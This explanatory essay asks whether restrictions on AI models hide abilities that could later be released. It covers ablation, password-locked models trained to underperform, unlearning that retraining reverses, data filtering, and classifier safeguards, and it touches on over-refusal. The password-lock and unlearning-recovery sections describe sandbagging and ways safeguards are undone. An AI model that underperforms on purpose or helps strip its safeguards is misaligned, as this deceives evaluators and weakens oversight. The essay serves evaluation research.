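It can be hard to tell where in the brain a drug acts. Two papers disagree about midazolam, another benzodiazepine, in experiments on transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C). According to *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference*, the drug impairs explicit memory, the kind people can consciously recall, far more than implicit memory, because it stops the hippocampus, a region important for memory, from binding the features of an experience together. *Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus* objects that a drug injected into a vein reaches the whole brain. In imaging studies, midazolam reduced blood flow to many parts of the cortex, and two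 studies that looked for a change in the hippocampus found none. So even when a drug mainly impairs one ability, that doesn't prove it acts on only one part of the brain.

### Abilities that never formed

The adults in these experiments had learned to count, read and plan long before they received a drug, which largely explains why their abilities came back so quickly. That explanation doesn't apply to an impairment that lasts throughout someone's development.

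In the poster trial, for example, patients who forgot the first poster saw a new one, and an hour later they all remembered it. Their ability to form memories had returned, but they would probably never remember the first poster, because benzodiazepines impair how well people retain new information. The review *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* describes this effect as anterograde amnesia, a loss of memory for events after the drug is given. Scopolamine also affects new memories more than old ones. Gedankien and colleagues cite earlier work in which it had little effect on people's recall of things they had learned before receiving it.

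If scopolamine cuts learning as much as it cut word recall in the experiment, a pupil who takes it before every French lesson for ten years will retain about a third as much as the rest of the class. Stopping the drug lets the pupil start learning French at a normal rate, but it doesn't supply the vocabulary they missed. An interpreter who takes the same drug once may struggle to remember that day's conversations, but will still speak French the next morning. On the day the interpreter takes the drug, both might do poorly on the same memory test.

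A filter placed on a finished AI model blocks abilities the model already has, as the drug did to the interpreter. A model whose training data leaves out a subject is like the pupil, who never learned the material. The pupil's case would still count as an overhang if the missed material could be learned quickly. The surgical patients needed a few seconds to learn a new poster, but the pupil could not make up ten years of French in a weekend.

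### Switching off parts of a language model

Drugs can affect many human faculties because those faculties depend on the same chemical signals. A language model has no chemistry, but it might have parts that many of its abilities depend on. Researchers look for these parts by ablation, which means switching off one part of a system and measuring what the system can no longer do.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads by setting their output to zero. Attention heads are the small units that produce attention patterns, like the patterns Baherwani and colleagues copied between versions of a model. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. A head's importance for a task is the model's accuracy with the head minus its accuracy without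 it.

One way to find the five most important heads is to test every head individually, remove the most important one, and repeat. This would take 5,120 runs of the model. The researchers instead switched off random groups of heads and used a regression to estimate how much each head had contributed to the losses, which usually took 100 or 200 runs. The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for a task and that the effects of removing several roughly add up. It finds the most important heads well enough, but the less important ones it identifies vary a good deal between searches.

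Most of the heads it found were specialised. Removing five that mattered for mathematics lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 points from 78.5, while its average on four general tests fell by only 1.0. Removing five heads at random lowered the maths score by 6 points. In another test, the model answered requests for swear words, for example from someone who wanted to filter them out of a website. Removing one head cut the number of swear words in the model's answers by 82% and lowered its general scores by 0.2 points.

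A few heads had much broader effects. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores after removing each of the three heads that Bair and colleagues call universal. Each head's name gives its layer and position, with layers counted from zero. MBPP and HumanEval both test writing short programs.

| Head removed | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | MMLU (knowledge) | Rhyming | Average of 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
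| None | 78.5 | 58.4 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| L1H29 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 66.3 | 29.1 |
| L1H31 | 1.3 | 44.8 | 0.0 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 42.3 |
| L0H31 | 69.4 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 56.7 |

Removing L1H29, one of more than a thousand attention heads, lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 29.1. Its scores on the maths and coding tests fell almost to zero, and on the multiple-choice tests it did little or no better than guessing. Only swearing and rhyming were essentially unchanged.

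Switching off a head doesn't alter the weights, so switching it back on restores the original model exactly. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching L1H29 back on would raise the score from 29 to 70 in one step, so a broad and sudden release of latent abilities is possible in a language model.

But the model may have lost the ability to give an answer rather than the knowledge behind it. Without L1H29, it often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on the maths problems. On MBPP it wrote the same function for identifying prime numbers whatever the task was, and on HumanEval it produced a string of punctuation marks. On multiple-choice tests it gave every option an extremely low probability. Similarly, a patient who is fully alert but cannot move will fail to squeeze their left hand on command, even if they know which hand that is.

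The two coding tests support this reading. When the researchers removed L1H31, the score on HumanEval fell to zero, but the score on MBPP fell by less than a quarter. If the model had lost the ability to program, both scores should have collapsed. The form of the HumanEval tasks probably explains part of the difference, much as failing to produce the right answer format held back some of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained. The unchanged swearing score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts profane words and might miss a loss of coherence in the surrounding text.

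Not all models have such a head. Bair and colleagues found similar ones in the two smaller Llama models they tested, and removing the most important one cut those models' average scores by about half. In the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the effects were narrower. Removing one head from the 14-billion-weight version lowered its scores by 44.5 points on coding and 19.7 on maths, but only 1.9 on general tests. The researchers report no universal head in the smallest Qwen model. The models are also small by current standards, so these results may not carry over to the much larger systems that companies sell.

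Even when a model can't do a task without a particular attention head, that head doesn't contain the ability. When the researchers kept the heads specific to a task but switched off most of the others, the model did poorly on that task. Likewise, a part of the model that many abilities share can unlock only abilities that the rest of the network has already learned.

### Common factors in test scores

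Another way to look for shared causes is to compare the scores of many models. If models that are good at one task are usually good at others, the tasks may depend on something in common. Psychologists study human intelligence this way, using factor analysis. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to 29 language models and 27 tasks.

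Factor analysis tries to explain a large table of scores with a few underlying quantities. With three factors, the score of model *i* on task *j* is roughly

*λ*ⱼ₁*f*ᵢ₁ + *λ*ⱼ₂*f*ᵢ₂ + *λ*ⱼ₃*f*ᵢ₃,

where each *f* is the model's level on one factor and each *λ*, called a loading, measures how strongly the task depends on that factor. The method finds the values that best reproduce the correlations between tasks. Researchers then look at which tasks have high loadings on each factor and decide what to call it.

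Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (skill at predicting text). For example, scores on school maths problems depended almost entirely on the reasoning factor, and scores on summarising news articles depended almost entirely on comprehension. The three factors were moderately correlated with each other.

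That is weak evidence for a small number of bottlenecks. The sample was small, the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly by the usual statistical standards, and the newest language model dates from early 2023. Larger models also scored higher on all three factors, so some of the correlation between tasks may arise because training a bigger model improves many separate abilities at once.

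A more basic problem is that factor analysis explains differences between models, whereas a bottleneck would affect many abilities within one model. If every model in a sample has a working equivalent of L1H29, that head accounts for none of the differences in their scores, and factor analysis cannot detect it. The same problem arises with people. In the alcohol experiment, scores on most of the six tests were only weakly correlated when everyone was sober, yet alcohol lowered most of them. Abilities that vary independently from person to person can still depend on something that a drug disrupts.

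Burnell and colleagues also found that models with instruction tuning, post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on language modelling. These are only correlations among models that differed in other ways too, but they fit poorly with the idea that changing a model raises or lowers all its abilities together.

### Most restrictions do not work like a drug

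The human experiments and the ablations both suggest that interfering with a widely used part of a brain or a model can hide many abilities, and that these can return quickly when the interference stops. But the comparison is limited because developers rarely restrict AI systems this way.

Fable 5's classifiers block certain requests, but any request that passes reaches an unimpaired model. Refusal training is meant to make the model decline some requests, not to make it worse at thinking. Data filtering and caps on training can prevent abilities from forming, as the drug did for the imaginary French pupil. Limits on working memory or thinking time are the most like a sedative, but alcohol's uneven effects suggest that even these limits would impair some tasks much more than others.

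In one respect, the comparison makes an overhang seem less serious than it could be. A patient does not gain new skills during three hours of anaesthesia, so Mashour and colleagues could rely on their volunteers' earlier scores. A developer, however, can keep improving a model while its filters are in place, as Anthropic did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Old scores from the unrestricted model then understate the abilities that lifting the restriction would release.

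## Abilities hidden, erased or never taught

Fable 5's classifiers don't change the model's weights, but developers can also restrict a model through training. They can teach it to do badly at tasks it could do well, try to erase particular knowledge, or keep a subject out of its training data. A model that has learned to underperform still has the ability, like the interpreter who took a drug for a day, while a model that never saw a subject would have to learn it, like the pupil who missed ten years of French.

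All three restrictions can produce the same bad answers, so researchers train the restricted model further and measure how much ability appears and how quickly. If an ability appears after a handful of examples, the model almost certainly had it already. If it takes about as much training as a new model would need, the restriction had either erased the ability or kept the model from learning it.

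### Abilities behind a password

The clearest tests use abilities that researchers have hidden themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when a request contained a password. To do this, they trained the models to imitate a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was not. Most of the training requests paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would work.

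The researchers could use the password to measure the hidden ability directly, then see how close further training came to that score without the password. This removes the usual doubt about whether such training uncovers an ability or teaches one.

They also needed to define when a model has an ability. They say it does if some reasonable prompt gets it to do the task, and they count a prompt as reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French dictionary.

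The locked models had about 7 billion weights, and most of the weak models they copied had 1 billion. The researchers trained the locked models further on examples of good answers, called demonstrations, without using the password. The table shows the results for the four main tasks.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Demonstrations needed | Result compared with using the password |
|---|---|---|---|
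| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one | Close |
| Solving maths problems | 12,500 | Often one | Close |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | Few | Well below |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close |

One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so it can only push the model towards answers it has already learned to give. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because a multiple-choice answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

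Answer format probably explains little of the gain. The researchers had first trained the weak models to attempt the tasks properly. So, unlike some of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained, the locked models already gave answers of the right kind, although the answers were wrong.

Restoring one ability often restored others. Within maths, demonstrations from a single topic or level of difficulty worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. When the researchers locked one model on both maths and programming, demonstrations from one subject generally restored the other. The result was similar when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU the effect varied from subject to subject. The lock also spread between subjects. When the researchers left one subject out of the locking, the model still underperformed on it.

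This is a broad and sudden release of abilities on a small scale. The same lock, a learned rule about when to answer well, held back all of them, and a few examples were enough to change it. Greenblatt and colleagues speculate that correct answers in general are a more natural category for a model than, say, correct answers in biology. If so, it may be hard to confine a restriction that makes a model underperform to one field, or to remove it from one field at a time.

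Training on demonstrations recovered only part of the hidden ability when the demonstrations weren't good enough. On code criticism, scores levelled off well below those the password gave, but came close when the demonstrations were the strong model's own answers. In another test, locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but worse than they were with the password, however many examples they received. So a short round of training may reveal only part of a model's hidden abilities if those abilities exceed those of the people testing it.

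An ability is also harder to restore if the lock was present while the model learned. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small networks that learned to apply a series of simple functions to a list of numbers. Restoring the ability took two to four times as many demonstrations when the lock was there from the start as when it was added later, though the number was still small.

Password locks may be easier to undo than some other restrictions, because a lock is a simple rule and the researchers had usually trained the model to do the task especially well before adding it. The locks were also imperfect, since on two of the four tasks, further training on a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved the score, which the researchers did not expect.

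### Abilities that nobody hid

An ability can be latent without anyone having hidden it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They asked the models for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs produced the right picture almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others did not. When the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request, or adjusted the model's internal signals for colour, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

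So the models could draw small blue circles before they could do so on request. To find out what was missing, Park and colleagues took the part of a finished model that interprets requests and put it into earlier versions of the same model. Starting at about the point in training when the other two methods began to work, these versions could then respond to ordinary requests. Baherwani and colleagues similarly found that supplying one missing component in language models restored most of an ability.

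The delay can last through the whole of training. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a model still could not produce women wearing hats from ordinary requests after 2 million training steps, although with internal adjustments it could do so from about 500,000. These were small models, and most of the experiments used artificial pictures 32 pixels wide, so the exact delays are weak evidence about commercial systems. Each experiment also uncovered only one narrow ability.

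In May 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues at the company Cylingo tried to distinguish a suppressed ability from a lost one in a commercial model. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, they rated how well models refrain from giving advice to people who mainly want someone to listen. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average over all nine qualities they rated fell by only 0.32, so the drop would have been hard to see in an overall score.

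The researchers then added one instruction to reflect and validate what the person said and to give advice only if asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's usual score. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75, which could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that training had suppressed the ability in GPT-5 without removing it. An instruction is a cleaner test than further training because it does not change the weights.

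The size of the recovery is much less certain. The ratings came from an AI model, and two judges from other model families put the gain at 1.67 and 1.50 points, less than half the original figure. The researchers' AI ratings agreed only moderately with people's own ratings of real conversations. The instruction also described the judges' criteria almost exactly. The result shows that GPT-5 can hold back when told to, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 knows when to hold back, which is the quality in question, because the instruction largely specified when to do so.

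Ordinary development later closed much of the gap, whatever its original size. GPT-5.4, a later model, scored 1.71 points higher than GPT-5 without the extra instruction.

An even simpler gap is between what models can produce and what they usually produce. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, asked three commercial models for 150 stories and 150 pieces of practical advice, and found none in which divine intervention or unexplained coincidence solved the problem. When he asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them 80% to 87% of the time. He did all the labelling himself, and listing examples of miracles is easier than building a good story around one. In any case, realistic endings are a default that anyone can change by asking.

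### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock their models without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. It can produce large gains in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

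Whether training seems to create an ability or only make it more reliable depends on how many attempts the untrained model gets. Suppose it solves a hard problem 2% of the time and reinforcement learning raises that to 80%. Someone who runs each version once will probably conclude that training created the ability. But in 100 independent attempts, the untrained model would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving the problem at least once, which would suggest that it already had the ability and training made it reliable.

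Allowing many attempts can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. If a problem has 100 possible answers, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 100 attempts. A fair comparison has to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, or use problems whose answers are hard to guess.

Some of the gain may come from answer format. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems but marks only half its answers in the way a checker requires, so it scores 30%. If training fixes the marking and improves the reasoning enough to solve 66%, the score rises by 36 points, 30 of which come from format. To separate the effects of format and reasoning, a tester can give the original model credit for correct answers in any form, or train a copy on the format alone.

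Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that large-scale pretraining supplies abilities almost indiscriminately, and that post-training only brings them out in a form people can use. On this view, a freshly pretrained model has a large overhang, which a comparatively short run of post-training releases. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that very large runs of further training can teach a model something new.

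Their locked models show that reinforcement learning can release an ability that was already there. On programming and code criticism, it recovered most of the hidden performance if the weak answers were sometimes right. On maths, it did worse when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-weight model that could solve very few problems. When the locked models gave random text instead of weak answers, the training had almost nothing to reward and generally failed.

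In each of these cases the researchers had put the ability in the model themselves, so a failure of reinforcement learning is poor evidence that an ability is absent. Its successes here do not settle whether reinforcement learning can add an ability, because the ability was already present. To show that it can, researchers would need to start with a model that lacks the ability.

Even then, it would be hard to distinguish adding an ability from making an existing one more reliable. In one of the methods Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model generated 640 answers in each round, trained on the 64 best, and started the next round from its improved state. A few lucky answers early can lead to a high score 50 rounds later. As with the 50-step job, greater reliability at each step could let the improved model finish tasks that the original almost never finished, even though it has learned no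 new kind of step.

An overhang also includes abilities that a short run of training can add, so the overhang argument doesn't depend on settling the dispute.

### Erased knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as facts that would help someone build a weapon. If it works, it is more secure than a password lock, because the model no longer has any hidden knowledge to unlock. For several years, though, researchers tested unlearning mainly by asking the model questions and counting wrong answers, a test that a password-locked model would pass while still having the knowledge.

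Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, the model's weights should give no clue to it. They should look just as they would if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948. In symbols,

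*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the model's original weights, *U*(*θ*) is its weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

No one can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. After making a model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Since the facts were independent, a high score on the fifth group had to come from information still in the weights.

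Deeb and Roger found that retraining brought back most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using facts about history, general knowledge and potentially dangerous science. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the method left the model's other abilities largely intact.

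That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 62%, regaining about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

More aggressive unlearning did not solve the problem. In one test on historical dates, Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that the model's accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Retraining still brought the dates back. The unlearning had damaged the model's access to knowledge of all kinds without removing the dates.

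The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger taught the model birth dates for invented people, then made it unlearn them. Recovery rates fell below 35% for two of the three methods but stayed high for the third. They also retrained a model that had never seen these birth dates, and it reached only 31.2% on the test, which confirms that learning some of the dates helps little with the rest.

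They suspect that brief extra training changes a model only superficially, which makes the change easier to reverse. They therefore advise caution with unlearning tests that use newly taught facts, since these can make a method look much more secure than it would be for knowledge acquired in pretraining. They also point out that a low recovery rate wouldn't prove the information was removed, because a different method might still find it. Their approach doesn't work well for skills, because someone who relearns half of programming will find the other half easier, even if they have truly forgotten it.

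### Better erasers, similar problems

Researchers have since proposed many new unlearning methods, but supposedly removed knowledge has continued to return. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering some of this knowledge from the same weights, with no further training, so at least part of it had been latent in the ordinary sense. This finding avoids a possible objection to the 2024 results, that any retraining produces a different model, which may behave differently for unrelated reasons.

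*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes levels of unlearning. At the shallowest level, the model stops giving the answers but may keep the knowledge in its weights. At the next level, the knowledge is weaker in the model's internal signals but may partly return. True removal is deeper still. The survey places most methods that adjust weights against the unwanted text at the shallowest level, which is close to a password lock without a password.

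An unlearning method can also look secure because it has ruined the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through unlearning and tested them on biology and cybersecurity. Two versions whose other abilities were largely intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Some others regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. Developers would be unlikely to release such a model because customers would have no use for it.

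*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why the knowledge returns so easily. A few main patterns account for most of the variation in a model's internal activity, and many minor ones account for the rest. Existing unlearning methods mostly alter the main patterns, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes to the minor patterns last longer, and a method that targets them substantially reduced recovery on three sets of questions, including the historical dates from Deeb and Roger's study.

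Other new methods have had mixed results. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed the return of knowledge compared with several older methods, but it did not match a model retrained without the material, the natural standard for complete removal. The method in *BLADE* (2026) did very well on ordinary tests, scoring 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness for the smallest set of facts to forget, against 0.828 for the next best method. But it also became less effective when the researchers retrained the model.

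Both studies used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, so Deeb and Roger's warning about newly taught facts applies to them. Both also retrained the models on the same facts that were meant to be erased. A model never trained on those facts would also improve, so some of the recovery is ordinary learning. The comparison with a model retrained without those facts is therefore more informative than the recovery alone.

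Developers may be able to estimate the risk in advance. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), researchers measured how accessible the unwanted knowledge remained inside each unlearned model before retraining it. Models with more accessible knowledge tended to recover more of it (a correlation of 0.35) and to need far fewer training steps (−0.70). But the measure predicted little better than chance which individual facts would return, so a developer might detect an overhang without knowing what it contains.

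The overhang from unlearning appears to be narrow. The experiments erased chosen facts, and mostly those facts came back. Retraining on some of them restored others from the same set, as it did with the password locks, but nothing suggests that unlearning a set of historical dates suppresses a model's programming ability. If it did, the model would already program badly, and its developer would notice.

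### Knowledge left out of the training data

Data filtering removes text on a subject before pretraining begins, so the model has much less chance to learn it. In the largest open test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

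The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the filtered subject, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes spot the right answer without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test, so the researchers used subsets of questions that were harder to guess.

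They then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, but the models remained largely ignorant of it. Safeguards the researchers had added to an unfiltered model in post-training failed more than ten times sooner. The difference from Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models is even larger, since one demonstration was often enough to restore those models' ability to program.

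But if the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took out around 42 billion tokens in the main training stage alone, though much of that was harmless. The retraining supplied 305 million tokens, less than 1% of that amount. The experiment shows that brief retraining can't replace the missing material, as the French pupil's case would suggest, but it doesn't show how much retraining would be enough. The models were also fairly weak to begin with, since the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached about 50% on the original test.

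Someone can accidentally remove a shallower restriction, such as a post-training safeguard, but a gap in the training data doesn't get filled by accident. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a business might train a model on its own documents. The post-training safeguards quickly stopped working, but the models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out.

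Filtering training data may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford tested it on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their preferred method removes individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. The largest model trained this way did about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

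The factor of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from data that leaves medicine out, not how much more training it would need if someone supplied medical textbooks. With textbooks, learning could be much faster. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust to deliberate retraining as one of the best unlearning methods, a large improvement over a method that resisted retraining poorly.

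No filter catches everything, and models can learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French, and the model still learned some basic French.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports on a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted text. It discarded over 8% of the training data, but only 44% of what it discarded was unwanted. Assuming documents of similar length, a filter with those error rates that removed 8% of a 500-billion-token dataset would miss about 360 million tokens of unwanted text. That is more than O'Brien and colleagues used for their retraining, though it would be spread thinly through much more other material.

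According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A field such as virology has its own vocabulary and literature, which a filter can look for. But flattery, for example, could appear in almost any kind of document, so there may be no particular set of texts to remove.

Filtering leaves a model's other abilities in place, including the ability to read. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract, which supplied the facts they lacked. Adding a post-training safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses the researchers tried withstood an attack that both supplied the passages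 and retrained the model.

Giving a filtered model a search tool could therefore close part of the gap immediately, without further training. The tool would supply only written information that it can find, which is less than a specialist learns from years of study. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with the same tool could look up the information without the model.

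## Refusals and filters

When customers run into a limit, the model usually has the knowledge to answer, but its developer doesn't want it to answer that kind of request. Developers train the model to decline some requests and add separate classifiers to block others.

Refusal training and classifiers both mostly restrict by subject, so removing them should unlock abilities in a few fields and leave the rest unchanged. The two Claude products are a good test of this for classifiers because they share the same weights. Refusal training is harder to test because removing it changes the model, and one experiment suggests that it can suppress an ability unrelated to dangerous requests.

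### Two layers

In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining certain kinds of request until it usually declines them. This behavior can be hard to remove completely. Anthropic tested some of Mythos 5's dangerous abilities on a helpful-only version, which still showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks.

Fable 5's classifiers for cybersecurity work in two stages. A simple detector checks the model's internal signals during every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a second AI model. The system combines the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation. If it blocks one in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Companies that build Claude into their own software get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 take over.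 Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The stolen weights would include the trained refusals but not the classifiers.

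Some safeguards lower ability instead of blocking requests. In April 2026, Rory Bathgate reported for ITPro that Anthropic had tried to "differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 in training, which is more like unlearning than filtering. Fable 5's first safeguard against helping rival AI developers also altered the model's abilities, but while the model was running. Early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Of these safeguards, it came closest to impairing the model generally, as a sedative would, and Anthropic replaced it with an ordinary block within days of the release.

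### The same model with and without its filters

The table compares the substitute model, Opus 4.8, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All figures are percentages from Anthropic. A dash means Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 taking over.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 69.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 88.6 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
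| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.7 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Firefox (working exploits) | 8.8 | – | 88.4 |
| OSS-Fuzz (control over a program's memory) | 18.2 | – | 32.4 |
| BioMysteryBench (problems experts could not solve) | 40.0 | – | 46.1 |
| Organic chemistry | 86.2 | – | 90.1 |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 59.6 | – | 66.7 |

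On the first three tests, removing the filters raised scores by half a point or less. If the filters had been suppressing something that all difficult work depends on, Mythos 5 should have scored clearly higher on these tests too.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Lifting the filter therefore moves a customer from the first column to the last. That is a tenfold increase on the Firefox test but less than a twofold one on OSS-Fuzz, where a model looks for unknown flaws in open-source software and tries to exploit them. The gain depends as much on the substitute as on the restricted model, and in the browser test Opus 4.8 often gains partial control but rarely turns that into a working attack.

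The possible gains in biology are smaller. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 1.1 to 8.2 points on eight of Anthropic's life-science tests. By September, Anthropic had made a newer model, Opus 5, the substitute for blocked biology requests, which narrowed the gap further in some areas. Opus 5 outscored Mythos 5.1 on three of ten life-science tests, including BioMysteryBench's hardest problems, where it scored 51.8% against 44.1%. A customer whose request involved such a problem might well have got a better answer from Opus 5 than Mythos 5.1 would have given.

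These tests mostly measure useful research skills and may miss the abilities that justify the filter. Anthropic also ran an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the teams without one produced better plans than all the specialist teams. Anthropic took this as its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might substitute for rare expertise. But the exercise didn't compare models, so it cannot show how much of that help Opus 4.8 could also have given. With only six teams, a few unusually good biologists could also account for the result.

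### When a filter interrupts other work

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the one general test in the table with a noticeable gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The safeguards intervened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks. If the interrupted tasks had been of average difficulty and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as on the whole test, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9% instead of 84.3%. The 2.6-point shortfall might be due to the interrupted tasks being harder, chance, or the difficulty of taking over a task another model has begun.

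Safeguards can interrupt a model often without affecting much of its work. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, in which teams of AI agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. With the safeguards on, a substitute model completed at least one step in 72% of the jobs, but fewer than 1% of all steps.

If each of those interventions had ended the job, as in the 50-step example, at least 72% of the jobs would have stopped early. Removing the same filter from the same model would then have looked like a large gain in programming ability.

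### Does refusal training make a model less capable?

Classifiers leave the main model unchanged, so any loss of general ability would have to come from training. In an early comparison, OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before post-training and 74.0% afterwards. Post-training did make the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right.

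That comparison is reassuring about exam knowledge but doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which can raise scores, and that gain could hide a small loss from refusal training. GPT-4 also predates models that reason at length before answering, and a multiple-choice exam would not detect losses in skills it doesn't test.

Later evidence is more indirect. Anthropic had both a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 and the finished model, so it was unusually well placed to compare their performance directly, but it says it did not. It expected their abilities in risky subjects to be broadly similar, which is plausible but not directly tested.

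The most visible drawback of refusal training is over-refusal, when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Anthropic found very low rates of over-refusal in Mythos 5. But even a model that answers every harmless question can get worse at some things after post-training. GPT-5, for example, got worse at holding back advice, though safety training may not have caused the drop.

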